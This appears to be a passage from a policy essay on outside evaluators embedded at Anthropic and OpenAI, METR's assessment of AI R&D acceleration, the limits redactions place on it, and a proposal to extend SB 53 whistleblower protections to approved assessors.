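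Two laboratories have voluntarily let in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

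METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows what such access can achieve. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Even if that is a good reason, readers must take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

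Bank examiners publish even less, since their findings are normally confidential. But a bank regulator can order a bank to correct a bad process, while METR can only describe one and depends on the company for access.

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues, but the list does not include outside assessors. This omission matters because OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research, according to Duball. Adding approved assessors to the list would protect employees who tell them about dangers that the company left out of the agreed scope of the assessment.
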